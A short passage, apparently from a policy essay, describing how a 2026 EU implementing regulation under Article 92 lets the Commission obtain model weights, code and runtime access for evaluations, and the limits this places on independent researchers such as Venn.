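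*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows requests for access to weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The European Commission may ask for everything the provider's employees can see. It may also set a minimum speed for the service, so that a provider can't frustrate a test by answering too slowly, and require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Providers that fail to give access face fines.

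These powers would be enough for every test in the Venn protocol that involves the weights. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and it has to consider whether they had contracts with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but doesn't choose one. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, which could prevent them from publishing the details another team would need to repeat a finding. Researchers can't use Article 92 to pursue questions of their own. Venn could send the Commission her evidence, but the article doesn't let her require an evaluation.
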